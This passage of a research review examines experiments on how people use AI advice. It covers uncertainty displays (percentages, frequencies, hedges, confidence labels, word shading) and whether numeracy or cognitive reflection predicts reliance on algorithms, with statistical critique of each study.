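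| Display | Low numeracy | High numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| "75% accurate" | 50% | 60% |
| With analogy A | 55% | 55% |
| With analogy B | 60% | 50% |

Analogy A raised accuracy from 50% to 55% among less numerate people and lowered it from 60% to 55% among more numerate people. Looking only at people who saw A wouldn't reveal these effects, because their accuracy was unrelated to their numeracy. Comparing average accuracy with and without A wouldn't reveal them either, because both averages were 55%.

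Analogy B would produce a correlation among the people who saw it. But if researchers pooled them with the people who saw only the percentage, the two opposite patterns would cancel out and numeracy would again seem irrelevant.

The right test is a moderation test, which compares the relationship between numeracy and reliance across displays. Although He and colleagues didn't report this comparison, they published their data, so someone could still make it for the 194 people who saw "75%" with or without an analogy. It would detect only a large difference, such as a correlation of 0.2 with one display and −0.2 with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a correlation of 0.2 with one display and zero with the other, a study needs about 385 people *per display*.

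Measuring numeracy by self-rating makes moderation even harder to find. Suppose tested numeracy correlates at 0.2 with good use of the AI, and self-ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores. If self-ratings predict good use only because they reflect real ability, they will correlate with it at 0.1. Self-ratings may also reflect overconfidence. If ability helps people use the AI well and overconfidence makes them ignore it, the two effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation between self-ratings and good use.

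He and colleagues ran a follow-up with 248 new participants, who made four decisions with each of the three analogies. The AI was right on three of every four. Reliance hardly differed between analogies, even though participants were much less familiar with French trains than with the other two subjects. Numeracy was again almost uncorrelated with agreement (−0.04), switching (−0.05) and accuracy (−0.04).

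This is better evidence that self-rated numeracy has little effect on overall reliance. But the p-values match a calculation with 744 observations, three per person, so the researchers seem to have treated each person's three sets of answers as coming from different people. The smallest correlation the study could reliably detect was between 0.10, if the sets were independent, and 0.18, if the second and third sets added no information. The study also had no group without an analogy, so it couldn't show whether analogies work better than a plain percentage for some people.

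### Frequencies on the skin-cancer display

The AI in the loan study had the same stated accuracy on every application, so the figure couldn't help people decide which recommendations to doubt. In the skin-cancer experiment, Cao and colleagues gave people a confidence figure that varied from mole to mole.

The 50 participants were mostly young, well-educated people from the local community, with no medical training in skin cancer. They learned five warning signs and then judged 15 moles, without finding out whether they were right. For each mole, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and answered again. Each participant received an $8 gift card regardless of how well they did.

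Cao and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's answer, and two added its confidence as a percentage, either raw ("82") or statistically corrected ("72"). The last showed the corrected figure as a frequency: for 100 samples like the one on screen, "AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 out of the 72" were actually benign.

The table covers the 375 cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. The last column includes only the cases where the person's first answer was correct.

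| Display | People | Disagreements | Did people switch more when the AI was more confident? | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 11 | 76 | No (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 13 | 91 | No (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Corrected percentage | 13 | 105 | No (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Corrected frequency | 13 | 103 | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

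Only people who saw the frequency followed the AI more often when it was more confident. They also avoided the common error of becoming more confident when the AI agreed with their wrong answer. In those cases, confidence rose by an average of 13 points out of 100 with no confidence display and 10 points with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points with the frequency. People didn't feel they understood the frequency any better than the percentages, which is another reason not to choose a display by asking reviewers what they find clear.

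People who saw the frequency switched to wrong answers at a rate 13 percentage points higher than people who saw no confidence figure. The margin of error is about 31 points either way, so it's unclear whether the frequency made these switches more or less common.

The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes on these moles. Its raw confidence averaged 90% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, but it classified one of the three cancers as benign with 94% confidence, higher than for all but four of its twelve correct answers. The share of participants who recognised this mole as cancer fell from 86% before they saw the AI's answer to 46% afterwards.

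Across all four displays, people switched to the AI's answer in 154 of the 289 disagreements where it was right, and in 46 of the 86 where it was wrong. Both rates are 53%, so people showed no ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose from 53% to 67%, because the AI was usually right when they disagreed with it.

A more recent experiment also suggests that people need well-targeted warnings. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people worked on a puzzle with an AI. Hedged wording affected how confident the AI seemed and what people decided, but hedges based on the model's own uncertainty estimate could do more harm than good.

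### How solid is the frequency result?

The 103 disagreements in the frequency group came from only 13 people. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so these 103 carry less information than answers from 103 different people would. Cao and colleagues describe the test for each display as a simple regression and mention no adjustment for who gave each answer, so they appear to have treated the answers as independent.

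How much this matters depends on how similar each person's answers were. If the 103 answers carried as much information as 26 independent ones, the p-value would be about 0.01. In the worst case, where each person's answers together counted as only one, it would be about 0.07. The relationship between confidence and switching is therefore probably real, but "p < 0.001" overstates the evidence.

The evidence that the frequency worked better than the percentage is weaker. Finding a significant result for one display but not the other doesn't prove that the displays differ. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference would be significant if the answers were independent, but not if they carried only a quarter as much information as independent answers. Everyone judged the same 15 moles, so a few unusual images could also have influenced the result.

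Cao and colleagues did account for repeated answers from the same person when they analyzed who switched to the AI's answer. Some participants switched every time they disagreed with the AI, and others never did. Participants who rated themselves more familiar with probability and statistics switched more often. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 2.27 (95% range 1.22 to 4.23). Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 69% chance if they rated themselves one point higher.

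This conflicts with the loan study, where self-rated numeracy hardly predicted switching. The skin-cancer result is the less reliable of the two because Cao and colleagues started with nine possible predictors and removed the least useful until six were left, a method that tends to make the remaining predictors look more important than they are. They presented the analysis as exploratory.

More switching isn't necessarily better. The AI was right in 77% of the disagreements, so people who switched often would tend to score higher but also accept more of its errors. The analysis counted switches to correct and incorrect AI answers together. It also assumed that familiarity with statistics had the same effect whichever display people saw, so it can't show whether the frequency display suited some people better than others, and 13 people per display are too few for any analysis to show this.

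### Does "72, then 51" make sense?

The wording of the frequency display contains a mistake. Its first number is how many of 100 moles the AI called benign, given as 72, but the AI's 72% confidence in one mole doesn't justify that number. Cao and colleagues got the second number, 51 out of 100, by multiplying the confidence by itself (0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518). That would be correct if the AI did call 72 of the 100 moles benign and was right about 72% of those.

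Suppose "samples like this" means moles to which the AI assigns a 72% probability of being benign. The AI outputs whichever answer is more likely, so it will classify all 100 of them as benign. If it is well calibrated, 72 of them will be benign.

If the AI chose each answer at random, with a 72% chance of "benign", it would call only 72 of the 100 moles benign. It would be right about roughly 52 of those and 8 of the 28 it called cancer, or 60 in total. The display therefore describes a worse system than the one people were using.

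"Like this" could instead mean moles that look similar but get different confidence scores. The AI might call some of them benign and others cancer, but nobody could work out how many of each from a single score of 72%.

| Confidence in "benign" | The display's wording | What the confidence justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Calls 60 benign, 36 of them correctly | Calls 100 benign, 60 of them correctly |
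| 72% | Calls 72 benign, 51 of them correctly | Calls 100 benign, 72 of them correctly |
| 95% | Calls 95 benign, 90 of them correctly | Calls 100 benign, 95 of them correctly |

A reader who divides 51 by 72 gets 71%, which is close to the right figure, but one who divides 51 by 100 might think the AI is barely better than chance. The choir problem in the Berlin Numeracy Test also requires choosing the right denominator, so more and less numerate reviewers could interpret this display quite differently.

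The mistake may explain why the display seemed to work. When confidence rises 35 points, from 60% to 95%, the last number in the display rises by 54, from 36 to 90. People who looked mainly at that number would have seen a bigger contrast between doubtful and confident answers. The longer text might also have made participants stop and think. The experiment can't separate these explanations from a real benefit of frequencies.

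An organisation shouldn't copy the skin-cancer experiment's wording. "Of 100 moles like this that the AI calls benign, about 72 are benign" would be accurate, but it only restates the percentage and isn't a natural frequency. The experiment didn't test this sentence, and it is unknown whether reviewers would use it better than the percentage.

### Guidance on what people and the AI do well

The loan study suggests that people need to know more about their own accuracy, and the skin-cancer study suggests that they need to know when to keep their own answer. In *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) tested a remedy for both problems. They compared people who saw only an AI's recommendations, people who also saw its uncertainty, and people who saw the uncertainty and read guidance on what humans and the AI can each do.

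The researchers registered their plan in advance. They wanted to know whether these additions would give people a better *mental model* of the AI (an idea of what it can and can't do), and whether this would help the person and AI perform better together.

Adding the guidance significantly increased "correct self-reliance", which means keeping a right answer when the AI gives a wrong one, and improved overall performance "to some extent". Showing the uncertainty alone improved neither. Correct self-reliance is important because it is the only way a reviewer can do better than by copying the AI. None of the displays in the skin-cancer experiment demonstrably increased it.

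The clearest benefit that Schäfer and colleagues found was that people held on to their own correct answers. This also complicates the idea that people mainly overrate themselves, because correcting that would lead them to defer to the AI more often. Some reviewers may trust themselves too much on cases they find hard and too little on cases they are good at.

Guidance of this kind could draw on patterns like one in the skin-cancer data, where most participants were right about two of the three moles that the AI got wrong, even though they were far less accurate than the AI overall. A clinic that found such a pattern in a larger set of cases could tell reviewers which features the AI tends to misjudge. A display such as "Confidence 94%" can't convey this, because the stated confidence is misleading on those moles.

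The guidance explained the display but also added information, much like the "bottom line" in Gleaves and Broniatowski's misinformation experiment. It might have worked just as well without the uncertainty display. The study therefore supports teaching reviewers about the strengths of people and AI, but it provides less evidence about whether such teaching makes a percentage or any other format easier to use.

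Schäfer and colleagues also looked at numeracy, need for cognition and familiarity with the uncertainty format. Their exploratory analyses suggest that none of these had much influence on joint performance. The difficulty and type of case and the uncertainty of the task seemed to matter more.

This fits the loan study and makes a large overall effect of numeracy less likely. But a trait can still determine which display suits a person even if it has no overall relationship with performance, as with analogy B in the invented example. An organisation could reasonably decide to work on guidance for difficult cases before it sorts reviewers by numeracy, but it couldn't conclude that every reviewer will read its uncertainty display equally well.

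To write guidance, an organisation needs enough cases with verified answers to learn where its reviewers are more accurate than the AI. It would also have to repeat this work when it updates the AI, because a new version may make different mistakes, and old advice about when to overrule it could lead reviewers to reject correct answers.

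## Correlational studies: who follows algorithmic advice

In the loan study, people who rated themselves good with numbers followed the AI about as often as everyone else. Researchers who tested numeracy instead of asking about it have linked it to the use of algorithms, but in opposite directions. Their studies are mostly correlational, meaning the researchers measured a trait and checked whether people with more of it behaved differently. Few of the studies varied the uncertainty format, so they provide little evidence about which display suits whom. They can help an organisation judge whether to expect its numerate or reflective reviewers to rely on an AI more than their colleagues do.

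### Two opposite results

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

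People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. They then took an eleven-question numeracy test. Among those told the advice came from an algorithm, more numerate people gave it more weight (a correlation of 0.21). Among those told the same advice came from people, the correlation was −0.12 and not statistically significant.

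The two correlations differ by more than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02, calculated from the published figures). Numeracy therefore seems to have affected how people treated the algorithm rather than how they treated advice in general. But the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.39, and it comes from one photograph and one piece of advice. Logg and colleagues ran this experiment before they began registering their analyses in advance.

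Two Polish studies suggest the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dzieżyk, Hetmańczuk and Traczyk (2020) asked 100 people in the first study and 181 in the second to predict the percentile real 15-year-olds had reached on a maths test, meaning the share of students who scored lower. Participants saw five facts about each student, such as socioeconomic status and how often the student played online games. A statistical model used the same five facts, and participants read that it was imperfect and typically off by 20 percentiles.

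After practising on 16 students, participants decided for each of 30 more whether to make their own prediction or use the model's, which they couldn't see until they had chosen it. They chose the model only 33% of the time in the first study and 31% in the second.

More numerate people chose the model less often. In the first study, a typical person with no correct answers on the four-question Berlin Numeracy Test would use the model for about 41% of students, and one with four correct answers for about 18%. In each study, the margin of error around the effect of numeracy only just reaches zero. Pooling the two studies gives stronger evidence, with each additional correct answer associated with 27% lower odds of choosing the model (95% range 9% to 42%).

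This reluctance probably made their predictions slightly less accurate. Predictions were about 6.5 percentiles closer to the truth when people used the model. Dzieżyk and colleagues report that numeracy didn't predict accuracy, but their analysis held use of the model constant, so it couldn't detect errors that resulted from using the model less. Using the model for 18% of students instead of 41% would add about 1.5 percentiles to a person's average error of 21.

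### When more reliance helps

In these two tasks, the first result is good news about numerate people and the second is bad news, because following the advice improved accuracy in both. These interpretations wouldn't be correct for every AI.

Suppose someone first guesses that the man weighs 174 pounds, which is 10 pounds too high. The table shows how far off their final guess would be with each of three pieces of advice. Only the first piece of advice comes from the experiment.

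| Weight of advice | Advice: 163 | Advice: 194 | Advice: 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 (copies it) | 1 | 30 | 14 |

Any move towards the advice reduces a person's error when the advice is nearly perfect, but increases it when the advice is 194, where a weight of 0.5 would double the error. Advice of 150 is further off than the person's own guess but in the opposite direction, so moving partway towards it cancels out much of both errors. Giving algorithms more weight would therefore make numerate people more accurate than their colleagues in the first column and less accurate in the second.

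When a reviewer and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mole is benign, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right in 90% of disagreements, a reviewer who switches to its answer in ten more of them, chosen at random, gains nine correct answers and loses one on average. If the AI is right in only 30%, the reviewer gains three and loses seven. We therefore can't use a correlation between numeracy and reliance to assess reviewers' judgement unless we know how often the advice was right.

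In a further experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues could calculate how much weight people should have given the advice. One group learned that the algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people's guesses. They should have almost entirely replaced their own guesses with that estimate, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it. Almost everyone underuses advice this good, so a trait that increases reliance looks beneficial in such experiments.

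### Professionals who ignored the advice

Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups guessed the weight of a man in a photograph and forecast three events, then revised their answers after seeing advice described as coming from either an algorithm or people. The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, while the professionals gave little weight to either (p < 0.001 for the difference between the groups).

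The professionals and online workers made about equally accurate final forecasts when the advice came from people, but the online workers did better when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they resisted advice, though the advice on the three events varied in quality. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome.

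| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Western sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| UK formally starts leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice had an average score of 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering "50%" every time. It could still have helped people whose own forecasts were worse than the advice, but comparing the groups' final forecasts doesn't show how much each group improved. The difference in how the two groups responded to the algorithm's label was also only just significant (p = 0.042). It is fairly certain that the professionals took less advice, but whether this made them less accurate is much less certain.

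The researchers don't report these participants' numeracy, so this isn't a finding about numeracy either. The professionals were older than the online workers, 67 of the 70 were men, and they made forecasts at work only somewhat more often (3.7 against 2.3 on a seven-point scale). Across both groups, people who said they were familiar with algorithms took less advice from either source. In the skin-cancer experiment, by contrast, people who said they were familiar with statistics switched to the AI's answer more often.

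### Do reflective people prefer AI?

In *Who resists algorithmic advice?*, the psychologist Heather Yang studied cognitive reflection instead of numeracy. Across four studies with 2,450 people in total, those who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test wanted more of their advice to come from an AI.

Yang and Gosline's earlier conference poster, *Cognitive style impacts preference for advice seeking from AI* (2019), reports the effect sizes for four samples of 183 to 270 online workers. Participants imagined having an investment portfolio and chose what percentage of their advice should come from an algorithm rather than a human. One sample also answered questions on health care, hiring and college admissions. Most correlations with reflection were between 0.20 and 0.25, but one was 0.02.

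The work doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. Yang's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists it as rejected by *Management Science* with an invitation to resubmit. The number of studies also varies between versions, and an abstract for a Harvard talk reports 11 studies with over 2,400 people. Readers therefore can't easily check which studies the totals include, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

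Yang's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Press '1' to speak to a machine*, gives the fullest version of this finding. It reports that the link between reflectiveness and the preference remained after controlling for education, comfort with technology, social anxiety and experience with AI. The thesis's summary doesn't list numeracy among the controls. Reflective people tend to be more numerate, so Yang's reflective participants probably were too, and either trait could explain the preference.

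Yang suggests that the link arises because reflective people expect algorithms to be more accurate, and these expectations statistically accounted for at least part of it. Expecting accuracy is a sensible reason to want an AI's advice, but participants in the investment task received no advice, so the task couldn't show whether they would use it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, directly tested whether preference predicts use. In two studies, people's preference for one kind of adviser predicted neither whether nor how they used the advice.

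The little evidence on actual use doesn't support a role for reflection either. *The Role of Decision Context and Cognitive Reflection in AI Advice Acceptance* (Sigmund, 2025), a master's thesis, found no significant effect of reflection on whether people accepted an AI's advice. Participants mostly kept their first choice, so there were few changes of mind to explain.

Reflection may matter more for how people interpret stated confidence. In experiments with human forecasters, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested it was justified. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence between predictions, even if this lowered their average confidence.

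If people treat AI systems the same way, "confidence 95%" would persuade some reviewers and make others wary. Wariness is useful when the system is overconfident, but with a calibrated system it would lead reviewers to doubt the 95% answers, which are the ones they can most safely accept. The finding about varying confidence is more encouraging, since a useful AI score varies from case to case.

### Questioning a chatbot

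In the study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot and were slightly less accurate than the chatbot. Afterwards they took several reasoning tests. Their accuracy correlated with numeracy at 0.25 and with skill at judging whether conclusions follow from premises at 0.15. It did not correlate significantly with cognitive reflection, measured with the low-arithmetic riddles.

Numerate people could have scored higher for several reasons. They may have already known more about law or medicine. They may have deferred to the chatbot more, which would have raised their scores because it was right on three questions out of four. Or they may have been better at noticing when it was wrong, the only one of these reasons that would make them better overseers.

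The study's regression results are inconclusive. Neither numeracy nor reflection was a significant predictor in the full models, which also accounted for the topic and for differences between people and questions. But the full models of accuracy produced no estimate, so this finding mainly concerns the probabilities people gave. Adding numeracy to simpler models, including those of accuracy, didn't reveal an effect either. These analyses tested whether numerate people moved further towards the chatbot's answers overall, not whether they moved further when it was right than when it was wrong.

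The experiment could hardly have answered that second question, because each person saw only one problem on which the chatbot was wrong, and one success or failure is very weak evidence of someone's skill at catching errors. Participants' final answers were correct on 72 of these 192 problems. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways.

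Looking for contradictions in a chatbot's answers may not work for long. The chatbot in this study ran on GPT-3.5, which today's leading models far surpass. Recchia and colleagues point out that the method would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another. It would also be harder to do better than copying the answers of a more accurate model, so any advantage numerate people had over this chatbot may not carry over to a current one.

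First reading the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers helped people catch its errors, whatever their numeracy. The half of participants who did this were more accurate than the others when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, but not detectably more accurate overall.

People often can't tell how good advice is. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects with advice from a GPT model. The correctness of the advice did not significantly affect how much weight they gave it. If hardly anyone can tell good answers from bad ones, numeracy is unlikely to help, and the AI's stated uncertainty may be a reviewer's only clue to an answer's quality.

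### Warnings, knowledge and confidence

Most chatbots give a much vaguer clue, a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better. They showed 500 American adults five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. A comparison group of 116 saw only the standard notice. The other 384 first read cards describing specific risks, each with an example of a bad answer, and some also read why chatbots make such mistakes.

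The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. People's confidence in deciding when to use one averaged 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

People differed in ways the averages don't show. Zhou and colleagues asked participants two quiz questions about how chatbots work. Among people who saw only the standard notice, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The published figures imply that the cards lowered this confidence by roughly 0.6 points among people who got neither question right and raised it by about 0.3 among those who got both right. The cards also lowered confidence among people with a low need for cognition.

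The researchers ran ten such tests on trust and confidence, and three were significant. Only the link between AI knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The result for need for cognition (p = 0.019) therefore needs to be replicated before anyone designs a warning based on it.

It also isn't clear whether the drop in confidence was bad. Participants rated how confident they were in deciding when to use a chatbot, but they never had to decide whether a particular answer was right. A person who knows little about chatbots and becomes less sure of their own judgement may improve by checking more answers. A knowledgeable person who becomes surer may only be more confident in mistaken judgements. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their question measures certainty, not whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

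Participants' comments suggest one reason lower trust might not lead to better decisions. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. With a calibrated percentage on each answer, they could at least start by checking the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Why do the results conflict?

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain the disagreement.

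| Study | Trait | What people had to do | What people with more of the trait did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues (first experiment) | Numeracy | Adjust a guess after seeing the advice | Gave the algorithm more weight |
| Dzieżyk and colleagues | Numeracy | Predict alone or accept a prediction they hadn't seen | Used the model less |
| Yang | Cognitive reflection | Divide imaginary advice between an AI and a human | Asked for more from the AI |
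| Recchia and colleagues | Numeracy and cognitive reflection | Question a chatbot, then revise a probability | No detectable difference in how far they moved |

**Advice quality** alone doesn't explain the difference between the studies. The algorithm's estimate was nearly perfect in the weight task and mediocre in the Polish one, but following it would have helped in both. The studies differed more in what participants knew about the algorithm's accuracy. Logg's participants read nothing about it, while the Polish participants read that the model was imperfect and off by 20 percentiles. A numerate person might realise that putting every student at the 50th percentile would be off by only about 25, and conclude that the model isn't very useful. But they would be wrong to assume that they could do better themselves, since people predicting alone were off by about 23.

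*Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) found in five experiments that people mostly followed advice from algorithms more than identical advice from humans, but the difference depended on whether and how they saw the adviser's past performance.

The task affects how people feel about algorithms. When Logg and colleagues let people choose who would advise them on a man's weight, 75% picked an algorithm over another person. Stackpole reports in *AI ain't for everyone* that 62% of people leaned towards human advisers in Yang and Gosline's early studies of investment, health and hiring. MIT Sloan (2025) summarises a review of such research by Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and colleagues, which finds that people turn to AI to forecast stocks but often prefer humans for decisions such as a diagnosis, even when the AI is better.

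This explains differences in average reliance more easily than why numeracy would raise reliance in one task and lower it in the other. One possibility is that numerate people did well in maths at school and so think they know what makes a student good at it. Few people have comparable experience of guessing weights from photographs.

People are also more likely to choose an algorithm's estimate over someone else's than over their own. In another of Logg's experiments, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. In *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, Bogert argues that studies comparing an algorithm with a person's own belief fail to separate distrust of algorithms from overconfidence.

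Yang's participants chose between two advisers, while the Polish participants chose between the model and themselves, which could explain why those two results differ. It can't fully explain the first conflict, because people in the weight task also had their own guess to defend. But they could move partway towards the algorithm's answer, whereas the Polish participants had to let the model make the whole prediction without seeing it first. People reviewing an AI's work are usually between these two cases, because they can see its answer but have to accept or reject it.

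**Self-confidence** is the explanation researchers mention most, but the direct evidence for it is weak. If numerate people rejected the Polish model because they were confident in their own ability, people who rated themselves good with numbers should have rejected it too. In the second study, they were, if anything, slightly more willing to use it. In the weight task, confidence in the first guess was unrelated to how much people used the advice. Neither result rules out the explanation, because confidence with numbers differs from expecting to beat a particular model, and the Polish researchers don't report asking about that expectation.

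Dzieżyk and colleagues suggest a subtler version, in which numerate people know that the model is better on average but want a chance of getting a student exactly right. Their own guesses vary more than the model's, so some will be exactly right, and people who care little about the difference between a large error and a very large one may find that gamble attractive. The second study's bonus for the three most accurate people could have encouraged it, but the first study offered no such bonus and found almost the same thing.

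Numerate and reflective people may respond more strongly to how accurate they believe an adviser to be. This simpler explanation fits several of these results, though none of the studies tested it. It would lead such people to favour an algorithm that sounds precise, as in the weight task, and avoid one described as imperfect and off by 20 percentiles. If so, calibration would matter even more in AI review, because the most numerate reviewers would be the most likely to accept mistakes from a system that states 90% confidence but is right only 74% of the time.

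## Experiments on other ways for an AI to state uncertainty

Many AI systems never show a percentage. A chatbot may instead write "I'm not sure, but this looks benign", shade the doubtful words in its answer, give a range, list several possible diagnoses or decline to answer. Recent experiments on these formats mostly report average effects, and the average for declining to answer hides opposite effects on two groups of people.

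### Verbal hedges

A verbal hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." or a label such as "high confidence". Readers need no arithmetic to understand it, but they have to guess what likelihood it stands for, and patients often misjudge words like "common".

Small changes in wording can matter. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it wrote "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well, according to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026).

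In the largest recent experiment, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's response about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw the chatbot's confidence as a label, a percentage or hedged wording, and others saw no indicator. The indicators slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was right. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether any version helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

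Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. As with "30% chance of rain", people are confused about what the figure refers to, so being good at arithmetic probably wouldn't help.

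### When the stated confidence is wrong

In an experiment with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence labels can strongly affect what people do. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer and could then change their own. Each AI answer was labelled to show whether the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

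The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its label fitted its answer on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and was "moderately confident" on the other five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels (95% range 18 to 23), but by only 2 points on those with reversed labels (0 to 4).

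The researchers report how people responded as odds, which convert to these percentages:

| AI's stated confidence | Started right, AI wrong: ended up wrong | Started wrong, AI right: still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 35% |
| Medium | 7% | 59% |
| Low | 12% | 86% |

High stated confidence from the AI made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Low stated confidence did even more harm when the AI was right, because most people then kept their own wrong answer.

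Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but these labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. No real system does this, and even a calibrated one gets some of its high-confidence answers wrong. A real system's labels would probably help less than the fitting ones and more than the reversed ones. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

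Since people act on labels they understand, a more readable format can do more harm when the confidence is wrong. Take answers marked "98%", and let r be the share of reviewers who accept them because of that figure, while the rest check. With a missed error costing L and a check costing c, the average saving per answer, compared with checking everything, is

r × (c − (1 − q)L)

where q is the share of these answers that are actually right. With L = 50 and c = 5:

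| Answers marked "98%" that are right | Half of reviewers act on the figure | 90% of reviewers act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | saves 2.0 | saves 3.6 |
| 85% | loses 1.25 | loses 2.25 |

A clearer format raises r, which increases the saving if the figure is accurate and the loss if it's badly overconfident. This assumes that reviewers who ignore the figure check every answer. If reviewers would accept every answer without the figure, even an overconfident one can help by leading them to check the answers with the lowest confidence.

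Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could happen when people underuse good advice, as they did when guessing a man's weight. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and exaggerated confidence would make those more persuasive too.

### Marks on words, claims and whole answers

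A single percentage can't show that a long AI answer is mostly right but wrong in one place, so Villavicencio and colleagues compared statements of uncertainty at three levels of detail. Their 192 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, four of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the responses or search the web before answering.

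Everyone read the same responses, but the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays, with 48 people each:

- **No uncertainty:** the response alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar with one percentage, which the model had estimated for its own response.
- **Relations:** a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words:** red shading that was darker for less certain words, with the exact figure on hovering.

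| Display | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Relations | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

Marking words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggest that the marks reassured people. If most words are unmarked, the whole answer may look well supported.

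Few readers would also guess what the shading measured. It was based on the probability the model gave each word while writing. When a word consisted of several pieces, the researchers took the geometric mean of their probabilities. If the model gives three pieces probabilities of 90%, 90% and 40%, the chance of the whole word is 32%, but the average is 69% and the screen shows 31% uncertainty. Neither the word's probability nor the uncertainty on the screen is the chance that the sentence is false. For example, the model may split probability between "start" and "begin", giving both a low probability even though they mean the same thing.

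Marks may work better if they show where errors are likely. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which highlighting likely errors in code made programmers more efficient, but highlighting based on the model's word probabilities didn't help.

People who saw the relations diagram searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no stated uncertainty. They also clicked fewer links, but the published click rates for this group are inconsistent, so it is unclear how many fewer. They did not agree with the AI more often, but they were more likely to say they had based their answer on it (74% compared with 68%).

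Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. That would be a serious drawback for a reviewer, because the same model produced both the answer and the percentages, and it might miss the same errors in both. But people searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), so the diagram may have helped them choose what to check.

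The whole-answer percentage made people less confident in their own answers but did not detectably change how often they agreed with the AI or checked elsewhere. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

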